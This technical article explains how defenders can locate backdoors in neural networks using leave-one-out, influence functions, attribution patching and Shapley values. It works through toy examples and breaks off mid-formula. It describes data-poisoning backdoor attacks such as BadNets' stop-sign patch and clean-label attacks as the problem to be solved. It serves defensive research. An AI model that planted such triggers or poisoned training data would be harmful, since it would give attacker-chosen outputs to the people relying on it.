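# Locating backdoors in neural networks with data and neuron influence estimates

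## Backdoors, components and what an influence score measures

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned rule that makes the model give an output an attacker chose when its input contains a particular trigger, and behave normally otherwise. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a word or a phrase. Inputs that contain the trigger are called triggered inputs, and all others are called clean inputs. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because testers rarely know the trigger and so try the model only on clean inputs.

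One way to look for the source of a backdoor's behaviour is to estimate influence, the effect that a single training example or part of the network has on some measured behaviour. Estimating the influence of training examples could help identify the data an attacker planted, while estimating the influence of neurons could help identify those that recognise the trigger, which a defender might then switch off.

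### A patch and a false label

The textbook example is a road-sign detector that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists their work as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu and colleagues started with 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs. They superimposed a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, on the bottom of the stop sign in some pictures and changed the label to "speed limit". Each altered picture is a poisoned example. They then trained the network on the poisoned and ordinary examples together, without changing its architecture.

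In most of the training pictures, the sign's shape and lettering predict the label. In the poisoned ones, they predict the wrong label, while the yellow square predicts the given label perfectly. The simplest way for a network to fit both kinds of picture is to learn the ordinary task plus an exception for the square, which is called the backdoor.

Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. With the yellow square as the trigger, the backdoored detector had an average clean accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector that Gu and colleagues trained on clean data, and an attack success rate of 90.3%. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled the sign a speed-limit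 sign with 95% confidence.

Average accuracy fell by 0.7 points, a drop that a buyer who checked nothing else would probably have ignored. The damage was easier to see in individual classes. Accuracy on real speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in a version that used a picture of a bomb as the trigger. The backdoor was much better hidden in networks that read handwritten digits, where Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another with a single bright pixel in the corner. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 points higher than in a network without a backdoor, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits did not receive the attacker's label.

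*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, adds a third measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model still assigns to their original class. If images that originally belonged to the attacker's target class are excluded, attack success rate and robust accuracy add up to at most 1, because the model can't assign an input to both classes. Of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 9,000 lie outside any one target class. If the trigger sends 8,100 of them to the target, the attack success rate is 90%, and at most 900 can still get the right label. Robust accuracy matters when somebody tries to repair a model, because a network so damaged that it labels every image "frog" has an attack success rate of zero, unless frog is the target class, but its robust accuracy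 is also low.

Small patches are still a standard test. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses a 3×3-pixel patch on CIFAR-10 and poisons the smallest share of the training data that gives an attack success rate of about 90%, because heavier poisoning makes a backdoor easier to detect. *BackdoorBench* varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 10%; the low end is 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. In clean-label attacks, the attacker cannot change the labels and adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. According to NIST, these attacks typically need more poisoned examples but assume a more realistic attacker. They also leave no false labels for a reviewer of the training data to catch.

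### Removing data and removing neurons

A defender who suspects a backdoor can ask which training examples produced it, or which parts of the trained network implement it. Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the methods for both rest on the same few techniques, the most basic of which is to remove something and see what changes.

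To answer the second question, an investigator removes a component, a part of the network that can be switched off separately. The investigator chooses how finely to divide the network. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) treated each convolutional filter (a small pattern detector that slides over the image) as a component, which gave 2,306 components in a small image classifier and 22,720 in a larger one. In a vision transformer, they used single rows of the weight matrices, which gave 82,944. In a language model, the usual components are neurons and attention heads (units that move information between positions in the text).

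Some evidence from the road-sign network suggests that a search among components can succeed. In its last convolutional layer, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was in the picture.

Both problems can use the same notation. Let N be the full set of training examples or components, and let S be the subset to keep. V(S) is the score of the model that results from removing everything outside S, and V(N) is the score of the unmodified model.

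| | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Items in N | training examples | neurons, filters or attention heads |
| Taking an item away | training again without it | ablating it, with all other weights fixed |
| V(S) | score of a model trained on S alone | score of the trained network with everything outside S ablated |
| Cost of one V(S) | a full training run | one pass over the test inputs |

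*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) uses this notation for filters. Shah and colleagues index by the set they ablate instead, so the set in their formulas is the complement of S.

All the influence estimators use V. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and subsampling methods differ in which sets S they evaluate and how they combine the results. None can evaluate every subset, since n items have 2ⁿ subsets.

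The parallel between data and filters is limited because retraining lets the network adapt. Without one poisoned picture, it may learn the same rule from the others. V(S) for data therefore concerns what the training procedure would have produced, and since training involves random choices, it is properly an average over several runs. Ablating a filter leaves the later weights as they were, trained with that filter in place. Ghorbani and Zou fixed the weights because even brief fine-tuning for every S would take too much computation. This also suits the search for a backdoor in a particular network, since a retrained one might behave differently.

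### What ablation puts in place of a component

To ablate a component is to replace its output, or its weights, with a fixed value. Write a(x) for the component's output on input x. The two common replacements are

- zero ablation: a(x) becomes 0 for every x;
- mean ablation: a(x) becomes the average of a(x′) over some reference set of inputs x′.

Shah and colleagues mostly set all the weights of a filter to zero, so that its output no longer depends on the image. Ghorbani and Zou fix each filter's output at its mean over a set of validation images. This stops information from flowing through the filter but keeps the average signal that reaches the next layer, which setting the output to zero would not do.

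Suppose a neuron's output averages 5 and lies between 4 and 6 on every normal input. Setting it to zero gives the next layer a value far outside the range it received in training. If the network's answer then changes, the cause may be the lost information or the abnormal value, and the change alone isn't enough to tell which. Replacing the output with its mean, 5, keeps it within the normal range. This doesn't work as well for a neuron that outputs 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, because its mean is also 5, a value it never outputs.

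Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the damage caused by the inserted value, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one or drive them into a state that never occurred in training. To separate the two, they searched for the constant that harms the model least. Any fixed constant deletes the same information, so any extra harm from using zero or the mean must be spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2-small, a 2019 language model, which had to complete sentences with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation and 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation. In that experiment, most of a typical component's apparent importance came from the value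 put in its place. The effect is large enough to worry about, although this is one small model on one narrow task, and the proportions in a backdoored image classifier could be quite different.

Shah and colleagues agree that ablation systematically shifts the network's activations away from their usual distribution rather than removing a component, and their method predicts the result of that shift. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such shifts across a wide range of interventions, and argues that they can be harmless or seriously misleading depending on how the rest of the network responds. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero ablation for its main experiments, but acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and repeats the experiments with mean ablation as a check. Such a check seems sensible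 while there is no agreed best method.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserves whatever is constant. Suppose a backdoored network has a neuron that outputs 0 on clean images and 8 on every image with the yellow square. Mean ablation with clean reference images fixes the neuron at 0, which removes the trigger signal, but with triggered reference images it fixes the neuron at 8, which leaves the signal permanently on. Both procedures are called mean ablation, so a reported result needs to state the reference set.

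### Choosing the score and the inputs

An influence estimate measures an item's influence on one score, V, computed on one set of inputs. Ghorbani and Zou treat V as a black box that takes in any network and returns a number, such as accuracy, loss, or the gap in performance between groups of people. Shah and colleagues usually compute V on a single image, as the model's score for the correct class minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong class. A claim about the most influential neurons in a network therefore needs to specify both the score and the inputs.

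The two obvious metrics for measuring a component's influence in a backdoored network are clean accuracy, computed on clean inputs, and attack success rate, computed on triggered ones. They can rank components entirely differently. In a classifier that Shah and colleagues had backdoored with a blue square, ablating 25 filters together raised accuracy on triggered images from 37% to 84% but changed accuracy on clean images by at most one point. If a component is inactive on clean inputs, no score computed on those inputs alone can identify it as part of a backdoor.

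The sign of a neuron's influence also depends on the choice of V. A neuron that supports the backdoor has positive influence if V is attack success rate, negative influence if V is accuracy on the same triggered images measured against their true labels, and positive influence if V is the loss against those labels.

Influence scores also depend on what the ablated model is compared with. Li and Janson score an ablated model by how closely it matches the original model's outputs, and mention agreement with the true labels as a common alternative. On clean inputs, the two standards mostly agree when the model is accurate. On triggered inputs they conflict, because the original model produces the output the attacker chose. A defender who ranked components by fidelity to the original model on triggered inputs would find the backdoor neurons near the top and might well decide to protect them.

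### Four neurons

A toy network makes it possible to work through all of this by hand. It has four neurons, so N = {c, t, u, d}. Neuron c carries the clean feature, say the shape of the road sign. Neurons t and u both respond to the trigger, and either can carry the trigger signal alone. Neuron d does nothing. The network has two scores:

- V_clean(S) = 1 if S contains c, and 0 otherwise;
- V_trig(S) = 1 if S contains t or u (or both), and 0 otherwise.

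In the toy network, the clean score stands in for clean accuracy and the triggered score for attack success rate. In a real network, both measures lie between 0 and 1, and ablation introduces the spoofing that Li and Janson measured. Ablating a neuron in the toy network only deletes its signal, so anything odd in an influence estimate must come from the estimator or the choice of score.

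## Leave-one-out influence

The most direct way to estimate an item's influence is to remove it, keep everything else, and see how far the score moves. This is leave-one-out:

LOO(i) = V(N) − V(N∖{i}),

where N∖{i} is the full set without item i. A positive value means that the item raises the score. As before, removing a training example means training again without it, and removing a neuron means ablating it.

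Scoring all n items takes n removals. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this requires 50,000 more training runs, and several times as many if the investigator averages over random seeds. Ablation takes far less compute, and 22,720 passes over the test inputs would cover every filter in the larger image classifier of Shah and colleagues. Language models can require many more ablations. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count a neuron separately at each position in the text, which gives 2.7 billion items for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. For both data and neurons, researchers have used gradients to predict the effect of a removal instead of carrying it out.

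### From retraining to a gradient

The influence function is a shortcut for estimating the effect of removing a training example. It estimates this effect from a tiny change in the example's weight in the training loss. Koh and Liang brought the method from robust statistics to deep learning in 2017. The derivation below follows *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026).

1. Training finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss, (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).
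2. Give one example z a small extra weight ε. The optimum moves to θ(ε), which minimises (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ). At ε = 0 nothing has changed, and at ε = −1/n the example has gone.
3. The gradient is zero at an optimum, so (1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
4. Differentiate this with respect to ε at ε = 0. The result is H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Hence dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).
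5. By the chain rule, the loss on a test input q changes at the rate −∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*). Multiply by −1/n, the change in weight that removes z:

L(q, without z) − L(q, with z) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

If V is minus the loss on q, the right-hand side estimates LOO(z). In a search for poisoned data, q would be a triggered input labelled with the attacker's chosen output, and a large positive estimate would suggest that training on z contributed to the backdoor.

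The training gradient gives the direction in which z pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the average loss is flat and small where it is steeply curved. The query gradient converts the parameter change into a change in the loss on q.

A one-parameter example shows how close the estimate can be. Suppose a model learns the average of 0, 0, 0 and 8 by minimising half the squared error, so that θ* = 2 and H = 1. Removing the 8 changes the parameter to 0, a shift of −2. The gradient for the 8 is 2 − 8 = −6, so dθ/dε = 6, and the predicted shift is −1/4 × 6 = −1.5. In this problem the predicted shift is always (n − 1)/n of the true shift, so with 50,000 numbers the error would be negligible. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes such first-order estimates as near-perfect for convex problems, such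 as linear and logistic regression, where the loss has no separate local minima for training to get stuck in.

### What breaks in deep networks

Deep networks violate two of the assumptions. Step 3 requires training to have reached an optimum, but Sindlinger and colleagues note that developers rarely train a network that far. Step 4 requires an invertible Hessian, but Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that neural networks are singular models, whose Hessians have no inverse. The parameters can move in some directions without changing the loss, so the curvature in those directions is zero and inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero.

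The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. This makes the formula computable, but according to Sindlinger and colleagues, such fixes also move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect it should approximate. Keenan and colleagues avoid the inverse by sampling parameter settings close to the trained ones.

The Hessian's size is a separate obstacle, since a network with 10⁸ parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries. The crudest approximation sets H to the identity matrix and compares the two gradients directly. K-FAC, a more careful approximation, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's block of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices.

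According to *IMU* (2025), Basu and colleagues found in 2020 that influence estimates in deep networks often failed to predict the result of retraining, and that their accuracy depended on depth, width and regularisation. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, think this verdict is too harsh and call leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy". Two training runs on identical data give different models, and one example among thousands changes the outcome by much less than this variation between runs. If removing an example raises the loss on q by 0.001, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, an investigator would need about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it to make the difference twice its standard error, so a handful of retrained models can't show whether the estimate was right.

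Mlodozeniec and colleagues also suggest why the formula might work even though its assumptions are false. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of one example's weight through every step of training. At each step, the curvature of the loss modifies the accumulated shift in the parameters, and the example's gradient adds to that shift if the example is in the current batch. They prove that, under certain conditions, the shift converges to the influence function with a pseudoinverse (an inverse that ignores the flat directions), plus a remainder along the flat directions that depends on the history of training. The proof requires training to settle in a minimum, but the loss doesn't have to be convex. On a small regression task, predictions from unrolled differentiation and influence functions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training, and the remainder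 hardly affected the predictions. It is still an open question whether the remainder has as little effect in a large language model.

### Predictions against real removals

Fixing the initial weights and the order of the data can also eliminate the noise. Training is then deterministic, and the model's output depends only on the weight given to each example, as *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the exact derivative of the output with respect to these example weights by working backwards through the training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the resulting predictions of the effect of removing data as near-perfect, and says that the derivative for one query takes about as much computation as training. MAGIC needs the data and a repeatable training run, which someone who has bought a finished model won't usually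 have. *MathaMAGICal* also reports that a running quantity in the calculation overflows over a full run because nothing rescales it.

Estimates that take less compute have done much worse at guiding interventions. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used a relative of K-FAC to estimate how much each fine-tuning example influenced whether the model declines to answer unanswerable questions, and ranked the examples by this estimate. They then deleted or double-weighted 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking and retrained with the data in the same order. The effects were unstable, not reliably better than those of random selection, and sometimes opposite to those predicted.

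Luo and colleagues found much the same for refusal of harmful requests in one of the models. On one benchmark of harmful prompts, the original model had a safety score of 0.792. Deleting either the examples estimated to be most helpful or those estimated to be most harmful lowered it to 0.784. Rewriting the answers in the examples estimated to be most helpful as refusals raised the score to 0.880, compared with 0.795 when random examples were rewritten. So the ranking did identify examples that affected refusal, even though deleting them changed the score little.

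It isn't clear which part of the estimate failed. The Hessian was approximate, deleting 2.5% of the data is not an infinitesimal change, and the ranking used the probability of particular answers while the tests measured behaviour. MAGIC's near-perfect results suggest that the first-order idea may be less to blame than the approximations to it. Scores from the estimators that need less compute seem more useful for finding possibly poisoned data than for predicting the effect of deleting it.

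Sindlinger and colleagues tested that more modest use. They trained small GPT-2-type language models with and without all the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction. For test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they checked whether influence functions traced the answers back to those sentences. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training examples contained the construction. For reflexives ("The boy hurt himself"), at most 30% did, compared with 100% for BM25, an ordinary keyword search. Many of the other high-ranking sentences were indirectly relevant; one about a boy who hurt his knee could plausibly support the answer about a boy who hurt himself. The study used small models and a single training run per setting, but it suggests trying a keyword search first when the trigger is a known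 word.

### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

The equivalent shortcut for neurons is simpler, because ablation leaves all the other weights alone and there is no new optimum to follow. If a neuron's activation on some input is a, and the ablation replaces it with a′, a first-order expansion gives

V(a′) − V(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂V/∂a.

Zero ablation sets a′ = 0, so the LOO estimate is a · ∂V/∂a. If the ablation zeroes a filter's weights w instead, the estimate is the sum of w · ∂V/∂w over those weights.

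The replacement value can also come from another input. In activation patching, the investigator runs the model on a prompt that produces the behaviour, but overwrites one component's activation with its value on a reference prompt. For a backdoor, the natural pair is an input with the trigger and the same input without it. (Kramár and colleagues would call the triggered input "clean", because they use that word for the prompt that produces the behaviour.) Attribution patching, or AtP, gives a first-order estimate of the effect of overwriting the activation. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many components the model has.

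Investigators use the estimate only to choose which components to test. They then patch the top-ranked ones for real, which exposes any that scored too high. Components that scored too low are a bigger problem, because nobody checks them. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these false negatives in Pythia, a family of language models with up to 12 billion parameters.

Saturation is one reason a gradient can underestimate the effect of removing a neuron. Suppose the probability of the attacker's output is 1/(1 + e^(4−a)), where a is the neuron's output, and that a is 8 on triggered inputs. Setting the neuron to zero cuts the probability from 0.98 to 0.02, a fall of 0.96. But the curve is almost flat at 8, with a slope of about 0.018, and multiplying that slope by 8 gives an estimated fall of only 0.14. If the trigger drove the neuron to 12, the estimate would shrink to 0.004 while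 the true fall rose to 0.98. A trigger that works very reliably may therefore be especially hard to trace with gradients.

In Pythia the main cause was the attention softmax, which turns the match between a query and a key (two vectors inside an attention head) into a weight between 0 and 1. Kramár and colleagues address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly after the patch and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

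The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers, which may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1, but an estimate that overstates the indirect effect as −10 gives a total of 0. To reduce this error, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, repeat the estimate for each blocked layer, and average the absolute values. This takes one backward pass per layer, and it helped less when they averaged over many prompts, since an exact cancellation on one prompt rarely recurs on the next.

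AtP\* is attribution patching with both repairs. It can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues add a diagnostic. They patch random subsets of components. For each component outside the top of the AtP\* ranking, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test on the difference gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect AtP\* could have missed. The bound assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up.

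### When either of two items is enough

All these repairs are meant to bring the estimate closer to the true leave-one-out effect. That effect can be computed by hand in the four-neuron network, but it does not help locate t and u, because either can carry the trigger signal without the other.

| Neuron | LOO on V_clean | LOO on V_trig |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 0 |
| t | 0 | 0 |
| u | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 |

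Removing t leaves u carrying the signal, so V_trig stays at 1 and LOO(t) = 1 − 1 = 0. LOO(u) is 0 for the same reason. Leave-one-out on the triggered score therefore gives both backdoor neurons the same value as the neuron that does nothing, even though removing both lowers V_trig from 1 to 0. This happens with the right score and without noise or spoofing.

A gradient gives the same result. If t and u are each 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, then V_trig = 1 − (1 − t)(1 − u). The derivative with respect to t is 1 − u, which is 0 while u is on. Under AtP\*, t would not be a false negative, because the method is meant to find components that have an effect when patched alone.

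Training data can be redundant in the same way. Suppose an attacker plants two identical poisoned examples, p and p′, and either one is enough to teach the network the backdoor. If V is the attack success rate, then V(N) = 1, V(N∖{p}) = 1 and V(N∖{p′}) = 1, so both examples have a leave-one-out influence of 0. Retraining without both gives V = 0. Real attacks have similar redundancy, since even the lowest poisoning level in *BackdoorBench* used 50 CIFAR-10 images, and removing any one of them would probably have little effect on the attack.

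Adding the individual scores doesn't recover the joint effect. For p and p′, both scores are 0, so their sum is 0, but the true joint effect is 1. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the standard estimate for a group is the sum of its members' estimates because it uses a first-order approximation, while the effects of actual retraining may not add up this way. MAGIC has the same weakness, even if it computes the derivative exactly, because it also predicts the effect of every removal from a single gradient at the full dataset.

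Language models show signs of redundancy too. Kramár and colleagues note that activation patching can undervalue a component when later components change their behaviour to compensate for the patch. Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, set the 100 highest-ranked neurons for each prediction to zero in three small models. In one of them, Pythia-410m, at least 99.8% of predictions stayed the same on all three tasks. In the other two, about 32% changed on a fact-checking task, but only about 5% on a language-inference task and almost none in question answering. Yu and colleagues conclude that much of the models' knowledge lies outside the neurons they ranked. Backup neurons or a poor ranking could produce the same result, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

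Kramár and colleagues describe denoising, a reversed form of patching that runs the model on the reference prompt and inserts one component's activation from the prompt that produces the behaviour. This helps in the toy network, where switching on either t or u when both are off raises V_trig from 0 to 1, so both now score 1. But if the backdoor needed t and u together, inserting either alone would do nothing and both would score 0, while ordinary leave-one-out would give each of them 1. An investigator who doesn't know how the neurons combine can't tell in advance whether to start with them on or off.

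## Shapley values for training data and neurons

The effect of switching a neuron on or off depends on which other neurons are on. The Shapley value averages this effect over every possible set of other neurons. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a search for a backdoor, the players are training examples or neurons, and V(S) is the payoff for a set S of players.

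Put the n items in some order and add them one at a time, starting with none. An item's marginal contribution is the change in V when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all n! orders:

φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ_π [V(P ∪ {i}) − V(P)],

where P is the set of items that come before i in the order π. Many orders share the same P. Grouping them gives the subset form:

φ(i) = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|),

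where S runs over all subsets without i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets that have |S| members. Each size of subset, from 0 to n − 1, gets a total weight of 1/n. Leave-one-out is the single term with S = N∖{i}.

In the four-neuron network, t raises V_trig from 0 to 1 if it arrives before u and adds nothing otherwise. It arrives before u in half of the orders, so φ(t) = 1/2, and φ(u) = 1/2 for the same reason. The subset form gives the same value because t adds 1 to ∅, {c}, {d} and {c, d}, whose weights are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12. The two identical poisoned examples p and p′ also have Shapley values of 1/2 each.

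If the backdoor needed both t and u, t would add 1 when it came second and 0 when it came first, so its value would again be 1/2.

| Neuron | LOO, either is enough | Shapley, either is enough | LOO, both needed | Shapley, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| u | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value finds both neurons in either case but doesn't distinguish the cases. Leave-one-out distinguishes them and takes only one more evaluation per neuron, so it seems worth computing both measures.

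### The properties behind the formula

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with all four of these properties:

- **Null item:** an item that never changes V, whatever set it joins, gets 0. Neuron d is null, and so is a neuron whose weights are all zero. The property matters for backdoor neurons that are silent on clean inputs, since they may never change a clean score.
- **Symmetry:** two items that add the same amount to every set get the same value, as t and u do.
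- **Additivity:** if V = V₁ + V₂, an item's value for V is the sum of its values for V₁ and V₂. If V is V_trig − V_clean, for example, t and u each get 1/2 and c gets −1.
- **Efficiency:** the values of all items add up to V(N) − V(∅), the difference between the intact network and one with everything ablated.

The proof uses all-or-nothing scores. Let w_R(S) be 1 if S contains every item in R, and 0 otherwise. Items outside R are null, so they get 0. Items in R are interchangeable, so by efficiency each gets 1/|R|. Any V is a weighted sum of such scores, so by additivity an item's value is the same weighted sum of its shares. For instance, V_trig = w_{t} + w_{u} − w_{t,u}, so φ(t) = 1 + 0 − 1/2 = 1/2.

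Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that game theorists see additivity as mainly a mathematical convenience, because the sum of two games often has no clear meaning. Additivity is easier to defend when V is an average over test images, since each image then has its own score. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of hospitals that can't share patient data but can compute neuron scores separately on their own patients and then add the hospitals' scores together.

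A null neuron always scores 0, but a neuron that scores 0 may still matter. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of two neurons that help if both are present or both are absent, and do harm if only one is present. Suppose V is 1 in the first two cases and 0 in the third. The first neuron added lowers V by 1 and the second raises it by 1. Each neuron comes first in half of the orderings, so its average is 0. Leave-one-out gives each neuron a score of 1.

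Efficiency requires the Shapley values to add up to V(N) − V(∅). Ghorbani and Zou write the total as V(N), which assumes that V(∅) is 0, while *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which divides credit among the three channels of an attention head, subtracts the score of the empty set. When V is attack success rate, V(∅) may not be 0, because a classifier with every filter fixed at a constant gives every image the same label. If that label is the attacker's target class, V(∅) is 1 and the values add up to roughly 0 even when the backdoor is strong.

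### Dividing credit or finding a mechanism

A defender usually wants to know which neurons to remove, and Shapley values, which divide credit fairly, don't always identify them. Suppose that 40 points of a 90-point attack success rate depend on neuron r alone, while the other 50 need at least one of t and u. The Shapley values are 40 for r and 25 each for t and u. Removing the top two neurons, r and either t or u, leaves an attack success rate of 50%, while removing t and u leaves 40%. *MinShap* (2026) makes the general point that ranking input features by Shapley value need not recover the best subset.

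Shapley values also depend on how the investigator divides the network into components. Suppose now that t and u each detect the trigger and r passes on the signal from either, so the backdoor needs r and at least one detector. The values are 2/3 for r and 1/6 for each detector. If the investigator treats t and u as one component, r's value falls to 1/2, although the network hasn't changed. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect for redundant input features. They also cite an example from the literature on explanation, in which either of two mutations makes a beetle's wings grow longer, but only at certain temperatures. People prefer temperature as the explanation because it is necessary and neither mutation is. In the backdoored network, leave-one-out reflects this preference more directly than Shapley values do, because it gives r a value of 1 and each detector 0.

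In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) conclude that Shapley values for input features in regression offer little beyond leave-one-out for the extra computation. When d features are perfect copies of one another and only one has a nonzero coefficient, β, leave-one-out gives that feature 0 and the Shapley value gives it β²/d, which is also close to 0 when d is large. Shapley values for neurons are diluted in the same way. If any one of 50 neurons can carry the trigger signal, each gets 1/50 of the credit.

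When neurons can cover for one another, each has a small Shapley value, but together their values can add up to a lot. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares this to the string section of an orchestra, where the others can cover for any one missing player. The total helps only if the investigator already knows which neurons belong together.

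The alternative is to search directly for a set of neurons whose removal disables the backdoor. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) distinguishes such selection methods from methods that allocate credit, and notes that selection methods seem to have no counterpart to efficiency or additivity. A defender has no obvious need for either property. But selection involves searching an enormous number of subsets, so a Shapley ranking is a reasonable place to start. It would make sense to remove the top few neurons, measure the attack success rate and score the rest again. In the 40-and-50-point example, u would score 50 once r and t were removed.

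### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the formula to training examples under the name Data Shapley. They derive it, up to a constant factor, from the null-item, symmetry and additivity properties. Those three properties are not quite enough to determine the formula, because an average that gives every subset equal weight also satisfies them. If three examples have an effect only when all three are present, the equal-weight average gives each 1/4 of the effect, for a total of 3/4. The efficiency property rules out this average because it requires the values to sum to the whole effect.

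The main estimator puts the training examples in a random order, adds them one by one, retrains after each addition and records the change in test performance. Each new example makes less difference as the training set grows, so the algorithm stops retraining once performance is within a small tolerance of V(N) and assigns the remaining examples a change of 0 for that order. Ghorbani and Zou set the tolerance from how much the score varies when they resample the test set. Even with early stopping, a single order of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images could require thousands of training runs.

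A second version goes through the examples once, takes one gradient step on each and records how the score changes after each step. Each ordering of the examples requires a single pass over the data plus the evaluations. The resulting model only roughly approximates a fully trained one.

Ghorbani and Zou tested the method on three small datasets with false labels: 3,000 emails, 600 of them mislabelled, and two sets of 1,000 images, each with 100 mislabelled. Checking examples in order of Shapley value, lowest first, found the false labels sooner than checking them in order of leave-one-out value. For two of the three models, leave-one-out did about as well as checking at random. These results are encouraging for redundant data, but they used test accuracy as V. A search for poisoned examples would need a score that reflects the backdoor.

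### Neuron Shapley

Neuron Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou published a year later, replaces retraining with mean ablation. Their larger network was Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. They combined three approximations to estimate the values.

The first is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws a random order of the filters and ablates them one by one, starting from the intact network and recording the drop in V at each step. Each order gives one sample of every filter's marginal contribution, and the average over many orders is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. When V was overall accuracy, they evaluated it on random batches of 128 images from a pool of 25,000 and kept another 25,000 for the final tests.

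The second is early truncation. Removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random destroys its performance. Removing more can't do much further damage, so the algorithm assigns 0 to the remaining filters in that order without evaluating them. This skips about 90% of the evaluations. The paper gives the cut-off as 20% accuracy in one appendix and 10% in another. Data Shapley truncates at the opposite end, when the set is nearly complete. With attack success rate as V, truncation depends on what the damaged network outputs. If it assigns every image to the target class, V never falls below the cut-off and the algorithm never truncates.

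This fragility also weakens the Shapley value's advantage with redundant neurons. In the toy network, t could keep the backdoor working by itself. Suppose, as a rough model, that t and u are instead two of 17,216 filters, and that the attack success rate drops from 1 to 0 once 10% of the filters are removed. Then t gets credit only when u is removed before it and both are among the first 10% removed. This happens in about 0.5% of orders, so t's value is 0.005 rather than 1/2. That is still about 86 times the average filter's share, so the method should find the pair. With five interchangeable neurons, each would get about 0.000002, far below the average, so the method could easily miss a larger redundant group.

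The third approximation borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best slot machines in as few plays as possible. Ghorbani and Zou wanted the 100 most important filters and didn't need precise values for the rest. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter and compares it with the 100th-largest estimate. If that estimate is 0.010, a filter with an interval from 0.015 to 0.025 is safely in the top 100, and one with an interval from 0.001 to 0.005 is safely out. Only filters whose intervals contain 0.010 need more samples, and sampling stops when none remain, within a small tolerance.

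The intervals come from the empirical Bernstein bound. After m samples, the error is at most

√(2 ln(2/δ) · variance / m) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1))

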